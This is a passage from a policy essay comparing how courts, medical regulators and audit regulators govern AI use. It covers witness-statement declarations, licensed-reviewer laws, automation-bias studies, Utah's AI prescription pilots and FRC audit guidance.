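The definition of generative AI in clause 6 leaves out tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or help with formatting. Clause 10 also permits work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement, and clause 9B permits chronologies and summaries. The exception for preparatory work is sensible but leaves a gap. A lawyer can have AI compile a chronology from thousands of emails and then go through it with the witness, who may absorb details and sincerely repeat them as memories. The same can happen with a chronology compiled by a person, but AI makes chronologies much cheaper to produce.

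Expert witnesses may use AI if the court agrees beforehand. The application must name the program and its version, explain how the expert will use it and the benefit of doing so, and identify any documents the expert will give it. The report must then disclose which parts relied on AI and, unless the court waives this, include records such as the prompts. The practice note's examples include software that analyses video or very large data sets. Lawyers may use AI to draft written arguments, provided they verify the citations.

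Bell (2025), in *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI*, explains that experts must keep records because they have to set out the steps that led to an opinion, so that the court can examine them and the other side can challenge them. An expert who cannot explain how a model reached its answer cannot do this. The expert's process matters because others must be able to test it, whereas a witness's process matters because the statement is supposed to record what the witness remembers.

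Bell's speech also lists six general concerns behind the practice note: invented references, poor data, bias, the reuse of prompts, loss of confidentiality and breach of copyright. None of them is about memory. Better or more secure software could resolve most of them, so they support a temporary rule. Clause 11 gives a more durable justification for the ban on AI in witness statements.

The court has made only minor amendments to the practice note so far. In January 2025, before the note took effect, the court clarified that preparatory work was allowed and rewrote the clause on confidential material (Supreme Court of New South Wales, *AI Practice Note*, 2025). Bell asked for submissions at the end of 2025. In *The year that was* (February 2026), Bell expected the text to remain "broadly unchanged" and an update to appear the following month. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian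 court rules from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still described the note as under review on 9 June.

### England and Wales: declarations for evidence, none for argument

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, proposed different rules for evidence and argument in a February 2026 consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. Trial witness statements would need a declaration that AI had not generated, altered or rephrased their content. Experts would have to explain how they had used AI and name the tools, except for administrative uses such as transcription. Pleadings, which set out each side's case, and written arguments would need no declaration as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them.

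The Council left out pleadings because lawyers already answer to their regulators and the courts for what they file. It also expected AI to become part of ordinary legal software, soon making it hard to say when a lawyer had used it. A declaration could then lead to more questions and delay. The Council worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

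Existing rules already require trial statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable. Special rules for the business courts also try to prevent lawyers from influencing a witness with leading questions. The Council could not see how AI could write the substance of a statement without defeating these aims.

Experts can legitimately rely on AI, so the Council wanted to know how they used it. It cited a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 experts said they had used AI in that role, and an American case in which an expert accidentally submitted false information. It also thought undisclosed use could give one side's expert an unfair advantage.

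Respondents largely agreed about pleadings but disagreed about witness statements. By the summer the Council was asking whether cross-examination and the witness's signed statement of truth were already enough, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). The Council's final report, published on 30 October 2026, nevertheless recommended a declaration.

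| | New South Wales | Council's proposal, February 2026 | Council's recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial witness statements | No AI generation or rephrasing, and a statement of non-use | Declaration that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the content | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
| Expert reports | Court's permission, then disclosure and records | Explanation of AI use, naming the tools | Declaration detailed enough for others to test the evidence |
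| Written argument | Verification of citations if the author used AI | No declaration if a named lawyer is responsible | No declaration |

The final version focuses on how AI affected the statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the working group as saying its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". This is easier to apply when ordinary word processors contain AI, but the word "influenced" is vague. A witness who asks a chatbot to make a paragraph clearer may honestly believe the substance has not changed. The February wording, which mentioned rephrasing, gave a layperson a clearer answer.

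The recommendations are not yet rules. The Council wants the committee that writes civil procedure rules to draft a practice direction. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that one judge had already told experts to be open about their use of AI.

People can support the declaration without distrusting AI. Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Work with the grain’* that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the Council, told an audience in Sydney in August that lawyers had "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI.

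### Victoria and the proposed American rule

The Supreme Court of Victoria allows people to use AI to prepare court documents if they comply with its practice note. They are responsible for the content whether or not they use AI, and they must verify it with "meaningful human control". This works well for written argument, because a lawyer can check an argument that someone else drafted. It protects a witness's memory less well, because witnesses can read a model's version of events, find nothing false in it and sincerely confirm details they would not have mentioned on their own.

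Expert testimony in American federal courts must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that test by presenting a program's output, such as an AI system's estimate of a car's speed from a video, without an expert. Federal judges have been considering a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test to the output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

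The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It was not in force in late 2026. Under the usual timetable, which also involves the Supreme Court and Congress, it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would subject AI output to a reliability test, which output from better software should pass more easily. The rule does not address a witness who asks ChatGPT to improve their account of an accident. That account is still human testimony, and testing ChatGPT would not show whether the account is reliable.

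### Objections to the ban

Critics point out that lawyers have always reshaped witness statements. Bell replies that faithfully writing down what a witness says is different from improperly reformulating it, which is unacceptable with or without AI. The distinction is sound, but the rule treats lawyers and AI unequally, because a witness in New South Wales must state that AI did not rephrase the evidence but need not state that a lawyer didn't. England's business courts already require lawyers to certify how they prepared a trial statement, and a declaration about AI makes more sense alongside such a certificate.

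Bell's speech also quotes Western Australia's chief justice, Peter Quinlan, on a more radical solution. Courts there had used written statements as witnesses' evidence in civil cases, but returned to oral evidence because judges doubted the statements reflected the witnesses' own words and memories. This addresses the influence of both lawyers and AI on evidence, but makes hearings longer.

The ban could also disadvantage people who write poorly in English or have a disability. Both systems try to avoid this by exempting some tools. New South Wales exempts translation and transcription. The Council's consultation exempted transcription and accessibility software, and asked whether to allow public translation tools if the parties named them. Other parties could then repeat the translation and compare it with the original. But someone with dyslexia who needs help organising a story, as well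 as correcting spelling, gets little from these exemptions. A lawyer could help, but many people cannot afford one. Dictating the account may be the best alternative, because the words are still the witness's.

Transcription also carries risks. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' transcription software was affecting the integrity of documents in family cases. A transcript that leaves out hesitations, or summarises speech instead of recording it word for word, can change evidence as much as a drafting tool can.

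Another complaint is that the practice note covers secure systems that law firms have built for themselves. *'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024) reports that Bell worried such a system might carry information from one case to another, but was "open to persuasion" if firms could keep each case separate. The January 2025 amendment allows people to enter restricted material into a system that meets conditions like these. Security is a good reason to relax the rules on document review, but not those on witness statements, because even a perfectly confidential model can produce words that are not the witness's own.

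The hardest objection to answer is that most breaches will go unnoticed. Seven months after the practice note took effect, Bell said that, according to the judges who manage the court's cases, nobody had applied for permission to use AI in an expert report. Experts may have avoided AI, used only exempt tools or ignored the rule. The English survey makes it seem unlikely that they all avoided AI, though it covered a different country and may have included uses that would not need permission. The detail required in an application also gives experts a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

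### What could expose a breach

In *Godwin v Godwin*, an English dispute between two brothers about their father's burial, one brother and his former wife used a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT, on their witness statements. They said they had written the statements in Word and used it only for grammar, spelling and presentation. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains that the original drafts were missing, so the judge could not establish what ChatGPT had changed. In April 2026, he treated the evidence cautiously because he could not be sure that the words were the witnesses' own.

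The judge needed no special AI rule to do this. But if the two witnesses were telling the truth, they lost credibility for something that a new rule might expressly permit, and a saved draft could have cleared them. A declaration would have warned them, before they signed, that polishing a statement could matter. This warning is probably more useful than the certificates some courts demand from lawyers, because most witnesses rarely give evidence and have no reason to know about the risk.

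Cross-examination can reveal AI use if the lawyer asks about it directly, as the law firm Ashurst recommends. Ashurst mentions *Matter of Weber*, in which an expert damaged his own evidence because he could not recall the prompts he had used. The records that New South Wales requires would prevent this lapse. Questioning is less effective when a witness has absorbed a model's wording. Rereading changes memory, and a witness who has read a polished statement several times may repeat it confidently and believe every word. AI-text detectors cannot show whether a sentence matches the witness's memory.

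The most convincing evidence is a record from before anyone used AI. In *R v FGD*, a rape case, the complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination. The court ordered an examination of the complainant's phone, which contained AI-generated practice questions with suggested answers. The trial judge halted the prosecution. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed that the AI practice was forbidden coaching but ordered a new trial, partly because the complainant had given a recorded interview long before using AI. Jurors could see both that account and the coaching material and decide how far to trust the answers in cross-examination.

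Civil courts could create similar records by requiring lawyers to record their first interview with each witness. The Council recognised in its consultation paper that, without a duty to keep notes or audio, AI-drafted statements could mislead, but it proposed only a declaration. A recording would show where a lawyer, as well as a model, had rephrased the witness's words. Lawyers would object that these interviews are normally confidential, but a court could keep the recording sealed unless the judge had a specific reason to doubt the statement. The recording would not show whether a witness had consulted a chatbot before the interview, as witnesses may increasingly do.

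## Medicine: a licensed person must review what the AI produced

Outcome rules are hard to apply in medicine, even though patients mostly care whether they get better. Harm from a bad medical decision is usually rare, may take years to appear, and can be hard to distinguish from the effects of the patient's existing illness. A hospital that takes the sickest patients can have more deaths than a worse hospital nearby. Statisticians adjust death rates for how ill the patients were, but the results depend on the method. Researchers applied ten such methods to 11,880 heart attack patients admitted to 100 American hospitals in 1991 and got conflicting results on whether 32 of the hospitals had unusual death rates.

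### Counting deaths or counting treatments

Chance would be a problem even if the adjustment were perfect. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) estimated how many deaths a typical district hospital would prevent by making the best use of heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives. They then calculated how many years of data it would take to detect a difference between hospitals from deaths, and how many from records of the care patients received. According to an editorial in the same issue, *Assessing the quality of care*, they compared two fictional hospitals that differed widely in their use of aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. Even under ideal conditions, death rates were a poor guide to such differences.

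The reasoning is easy to reproduce for aspirin alone. In ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 patients published in 1988, 11.8% of those who did not receive aspirin died of heart or circulatory causes within five weeks, compared with 9.4% of those who did. Suppose one hospital gives aspirin to 90% of its heart attack patients and another to 50%. If nothing else differs, their death rates should be about 9.6% and 10.6%. The number of patients needed from each hospital to tell two rates p and r apart is roughly

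7.85 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The formula gives a sample of about 15,500 patients per hospital for comparing death rates and 17 for comparing the share of patients who received aspirin. A hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year would need 39 years to treat enough patients for the first comparison and about two weeks for the second. If the hospitals differed in several treatments and their death rates were 9% and 12%, comparing death rates would still take four years.

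Treatment records have limits too. HealthDay's *Hospital ratings do not always indicate patient outcomes* describes a study of 962 American hospitals by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz and colleagues. Process measures such as aspirin and beta blocker use were only weakly associated with deaths within 30 days, and together they explained about 6% of the variation in those deaths between hospitals. Aspirin can still help patients, but most of the variation comes from other things, including parts of care that nobody recorded. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a review of 36 studies, found conflicting results even among studies that used the same approach. In one, hospitals that followed recommended care more closely had fewer deaths, and in another they did not.

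A process measure in medicine is only as good as the evidence that the process helps patients. Such evidence exists for giving aspirin. A rule requiring a licensed person to review AI output needs the same kind of evidence, showing that reviewers find the errors.

### Laws that require a licensed reviewer

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the provider who requested the care. Insurers may still let software approve requests by itself, which makes sense because a wrongful denial is the error that hurts the patient. The law also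 requires insurers to periodically review how their tools perform.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. AI may not provide therapy, talk to clients in a therapeutic role or detect their emotions. A licensed therapist may use it for administrative work, but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts before using the plan. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Outcomes are even harder to measure in therapy than in heart care, which is a reason to regulate the process instead. But the law does not apply to self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company can avoid it by calling its chatbot a wellness companion.

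California's Assembly Bill 3030, which also took effect in January 2025, is mainly a disclosure rule. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, it must tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders, bills, or any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

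The exemption has a sensible purpose, because a message that a doctor has properly checked is much like one the doctor wrote. But suppose a clinic sends 200 AI-drafted messages a day. Reading each draft against the patient's record takes a minute, or more than three hours in all, while clicking "approve" takes three seconds, or ten minutes a day. Including a notice takes no time, but patients may trust the message less. A clinic can therefore drop the notice by clicking "approve" without reading, in a twentieth of the time a proper check takes. This is like the $2 sham check in the earlier illustration, except that the clinic is also rewarded by being allowed to drop the notice. The patients who most need the notice, because nobody has checked their messages, then don't get it.

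Abolishing the exemption would leave clinics that review carefully with no advantage over those that don't. A better rule might always require a notice naming the person who checked the draft. Any errors would then appear under the provider's name, and patients would know whom to ask.

### How often doctors catch planted errors

To test how well doctors review AI output, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. AB 3030's exemption from disclosure covers almost exactly this situation, in which a doctor reviews an AI draft before sending it.

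Training doctors to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.) The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half the doctors got sound suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with errors in three of the cases.

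The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The raw gap is 11.6 points, and the newsletter's other figure of 14 is probably the gap after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy fell by about 23 points on those cases. AI-Rx mistakenly presents this as the effect of using AI, since both groups had it. The trial shows how much less accurate doctors were with wrong advice than with right advice, but it can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

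Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
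|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The best group in this study corrected fewer than half of the errors, whereas the earlier illustration assumed that a check catches 80%. The study used a simulated product with a 30% error rate, so its figures do not carry over directly to a hospital. The bias could be weaker in practice because doctors learn which tools to distrust, or stronger because people tend to stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct suggestions in a row.

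*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that having the software explain its reasoning doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. This complicates the theory that a process rule is justified when outputs are hard to verify, because reviewers are likely to notice less in the outputs where regulators need them most.

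A reviewer can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it evidently ignored or overrode much of what it got right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this drawback of review has probably grown, at least for written cases with no patient present.

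### Signatures without review

The best-known case of sham review in American medicine involved little or no AI. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and ProPublica's Maya Miller and David Armstrong examined PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each test or procedure. If it wasn't, a doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

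The reviews took 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000. Cigna also had little to fear from wrong decisions, because it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. The company called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost care that patients had already received. The reporting and the company's account of the system could both be true, since a quick rule may well be right about most vitamin tests. But patients could learn almost nothing from the doctor's signature on their denials.

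SB 1120 would forbid a denial made in 1.2 seconds, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. A regulator would still have to obtain the insurer's logs to learn how long the review took, because a signed denial looks the same whether or not the reviewer was careful.

Engineers have faced this problem for much longer. American states require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many buildings, and some engineers have sold their seals to people who drew up plans without their involvement, a practice known as plan stamping. Licensing rules therefore require "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings does not count if the engineer took no part in the design. Florida also requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions in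 enough detail to leave little doubt about their competence, much as the systemd project expects of people who contribute code.

Most laws on AI in medicine accept a kind of review that engineers reject under responsible charge, because a doctor who reads a finished AI draft took no part in preparing it. Applying responsible charge to every patient message would remove most of the time that AI saves. It makes more sense for decisions that can cause great harm, though even there a stamp alone does not prevent harm. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the supporting rods had doubled the load on one connection. The engineering firm had stamped the drawings showing the change, but nobody had checked whether the connection could bear the weight. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

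### The argument that human review legitimises bad tools

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms acceptable, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who has the last word. Vendors and agencies then escape responsibility, and the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of catching the error.

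An invented example shows how this could happen in medicine. Suppose doctors working alone get 5% of decisions wrong, and an AI tool gets 10% wrong. A regulator who assumes that reviewers will correct 90% of the tool's errors expects 1% of decisions to be wrong after review and approves the tool. If reviewers actually correct only 30% of the errors, 7% of decisions are still wrong, and patients are worse off than they were without the tool. Without a review rule, the regulator would have compared 10% with 5% and rejected the tool.

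The example works only because the tool is worse than the doctors. If the tool got 4% wrong, the same weak review would leave 2.8% wrong, which is better than either the tool or the doctors alone. Green's argument is therefore a reason to measure the tool and the reviewers before relying on either. Green proposes something similar, that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the case to public review before adoption. Defenders of human review can fairly reply that once a tool is in use, catching 30% of its errors is better than catching none, but Green is concerned with how the tool came to be used.

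### Ways to check the reviewers

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time per case. It would have exposed Cigna's system, and software already records how long a file stays open. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and any single minimum will be too long for a repeat prescription and too short for a complicated cancer case. Time logs are more useful for finding implausibly fast reviews than for confirming that slow ones were careful.

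Regulators could also audit overrides, cases where the reviewer rejected the AI's output, but a low override rate is hard to interpret. If doctors override five of 1,000 recommendations, the AI may have made five errors and the doctors caught them all, or it may have made 50 and they caught only five. Reviewers who know their overrides are being counted can also make trivial changes to look attentive.

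Planted errors can test whether a doctor catches the AI's mistakes. Airport security already tests its screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. In medicine, the software would occasionally insert a faulty recommendation and withdraw it before it could reach a patient. Suppose a good reviewer corrects 80% of errors, a poor one corrects 20%, and anyone who corrects five or fewer of ten planted errors fails. The test would wrongly fail the good reviewer about 3% of the time and pass the poor one less than 1% of the time. With one planted error in every 50 cases, a doctor who reviews 100 cases a day would finish the test in a working week. Conferences can't test peer reviewers this way because each one reads too few papers.

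The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. If they were obvious mistakes, such as a tenfold overdose, reviewers who miss subtle errors would still score well. Planting errors would also take up doctors' time, and some doctors would resent the test. But it would let a regulator learn whether reviewers are paying attention without waiting for a patient to be harmed or trusting a signature.

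### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is trying to reduce human review in stages. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. One of them, Doctronic, has software that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old prescription or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe anything new, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

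The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets a 12-month term that can be extended once by up to 12 months. Doctronic's service started in January 2026. A second company, Nolla Health, launched a pilot in September that issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Both pilots loosen the review as the number of patients grows.

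| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them | Next 1,000 patients, every case | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded an immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They had learned of it only after it started, and they warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody assessed their refills. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every refill. That answers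 the objection to the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer group, similarly objected that review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious.

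The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first hesitated, and at least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. Counting a renewal as right if either doctor approves it is generous. The figure would stay at 91% if either doctor's doubts were enough to count a renewal as wrong. The doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they would have missed anything it failed to ask. Agreement is also a weak test if doctors tend to accept whatever the software recommends, as the planted-error studies suggest.

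The later stages replace prior approval with monitoring. Doctronic's benchmarks are the share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, successful transmission to pharmacies, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, customer satisfaction and speed. These don't directly measure patients' health, but the company must also report any complaint or harm it learns about, and an annual review is supposed to cover clinical outcomes. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

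Harm from a refill is too rare for a pilot of this size to detect. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. Suppose one patient in 1,000 normally suffers serious harm after a renewal, and the AI doubles that rate. By the formula used for the two hospitals, detecting the difference would take about 23,500 patients with AI renewals and as many without. Rare harms matter because Doctronic's list of 191 drugs includes blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

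Utah is therefore in the position that Mant and Hicks described, with agreement with doctors as the substitute measure in place of aspirin records. It would be a better substitute if some of the doctors decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, or if the software occasionally showed them a renewal that should be rejected. The company's incentives also need watching, because speed and customer satisfaction both improve when the software approves more renewals. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had found the software overcautious and could "tune the system" to approve more. The state says it is in no hurry for that to happen.

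Federal law may still apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal review. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to step in.

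The agreement openly allows Doctronic's renewals to go out under the name of a doctor who had no contact with the patient, and Utah promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. An engineer who sealed plans on those terms could lose the right to practise. Patients can still sue the company, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's errors injure someone, TechTarget reports. She also warns that vendors may change a tool substantially after regulators accept it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

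## Audit and consulting firms: making the firm manage its own AI

A company prepares its own accounts, and an independent audit firm then gives an opinion on whether they contain serious errors or fraud. Investors see the opinion but almost none of the work behind it. Most accounts are free of serious problems, so an auditor who checks very little will still usually give the right opinion.

Suppose 2% of companies prepare seriously misleading accounts. A careful audit firm catches 80% of these and a careless one 20%, and half of those missed are eventually exposed. A scandal then follows 0.2% of the careful firm's audits and 0.8% of the careless firm's. Telling the two firms apart reliably would take about 2,200 audits from each, by the formula used earlier to compare two hospitals. A scandal doesn't prove that the audit was poor either, because audits offer only reasonable assurance, and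 managers who forge documents together can deceive a careful auditor.

Inspectors therefore read the working papers, the file in which auditors record their tests, evidence and judgements. In Britain, inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) select particular areas of an audit, then assess whether the auditors had enough suitable evidence and made appropriate judgements, according to the FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* (2025). The FRC's 2026 review covered 116 inspected audits, and the auditors' work needed no more than limited improvements in 79% of them, though this doesn't show how many of the accounts were right, according to figures in CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026).

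### Why audit regulators rely on management rules

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, management rules make most sense where results are costly to assess and firms differ, as in audit. The British standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires each firm to run a quality management system that responds to the risks the firm itself identifies (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*). Anthony Barrett, who heads supervision at the FRC, says there is "no one-size-fits-all approach to delivering audit quality" (FRC, 2026).

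The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a similar standard, QC 1000, due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). In June the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul the standard and the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

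The FRC has published more detailed guidance on AI, which explains how firms can meet the existing standards. Firms still answer only to those standards, and the FRC has not written a separate AI rule.

### What firms write down and what inspectors can see

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) sets out which records it expects firms to keep centrally and which on each audit file.

| Where | What the firm records |
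|---|---|
| Central records, for every AI tool | What the tool does and when staff may use it, how the firm developed or chose it, why the firm trusts it, what training staff receive, and how users can make sense of its output |
| Audit file, if the tool assesses risks or gathers evidence | The version, the data or prompts, why the team thought the tool suitable, and how it used the output |
| Audit file, if the tool only assists, for example by drafting working papers | Possibly nothing |

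In an invented example in the guidance, a firm builds a tool that searches a retailer's journals, the individual entries in its accounting records, for unusual ones that might be fraudulent. The tool flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that these values are correct and realise that the unflagged entries with the same description might be the suspicious ones. They investigate and find that those entries have the wrong description but record genuine transactions. The auditors could do this only because the tool showed which features had made an entry look unusual. An inspector can later follow the same reasoning on the file.

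If an audit team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets it use professional judgement about whether to record every run or only the last. A team under time pressure could adjust the settings until the tool flagged few entries, then record only that run, leaving earlier results that an inspector would want to know about out of the audit file.

The other gap concerns AI tools that draft working papers. The FRC sees no need to record these tools if an experienced auditor could understand the basis of the opinion without knowing about them. This is reasonable if the paper is accurate, and the FRC worries that too much documentation takes time from the audit. But inspectors judge an audit largely from its papers, and AI can write a convincing account of a test that nobody performed properly. Bank confirmations, invoices and computer logs are therefore better evidence of the work than a well-written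 memo.

### Did firms measure whether their tools improved audits?

The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve software for use in audits. All six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but some had no formal written policy for this, and only two listed a tool's limitations on the approval form. The firms also recognised that AI brought risks their procedures might not cover and were planning changes.

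After releasing AI tools, the largest firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. A management rule is supposed to make a firm find out whether its controls work, but none of these firms had formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms gave these answers in the second quarter of 2024 and may have improved since.

KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain, Emily Jefferis, called AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter" in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). She said that KPMG tracked adoption closely and was near its target of giving AI to every auditor for every audit. Adoption is a poor measure of quality, since auditors may use a tool to save time even if it misses most frauds.

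A firm can measure part of the effect. It could add 50 invented fraudulent entries to copies of real ledgers and compare how many the new tool and the old method find. It could also run the tool on old accounts that later proved false. These tests would show whether a journal-testing tool is better than the one it replaced, but they would not cover an auditor's judgement about, say, the value of a disputed asset.

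The FRC encouraged firms to develop such measures. In March 2026 it published its next major document, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Agentic AI systems carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance notes that monitoring a tool's performance and its effect on audits "may provide valuable information", but firms remain free to decide how much monitoring to do.

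### How much human review is enough?

The March guidance treats human review as one of four ways to reduce errors, along with good design, testing before release, and training and rules for staff. A firm can review less if a tool performs consistently well in tests. It can also accept a less reliable tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find a serious error. For example, a tool that checks every transaction imperfectly might be better than a person who checks 50 carefully.

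Making the firm manage its own AI is more flexible than a rule that a human must check everything, and it avoids some of the pointless checks such a rule can require. But it depends on the firm testing its AI honestly and competently, and the firm has a commercial interest in reviewing less.

In one of the FRC's examples, a firm uses AI to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. The tool must cite the passage behind each point, but auditors still have to read the minutes because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough for them to skip this step. The medical studies of automation bias suggest that an auditor who reads the summary first may notice only the points it mentioned when reading the minutes. The FRC warns about this bias and says a reviewer could form an independent view first, for instance by listing the main risks before looking at the AI's list.

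Whatever the tool does, the firm and the partner in charge of the audit keep full responsibility for its quality, according to the FRC.

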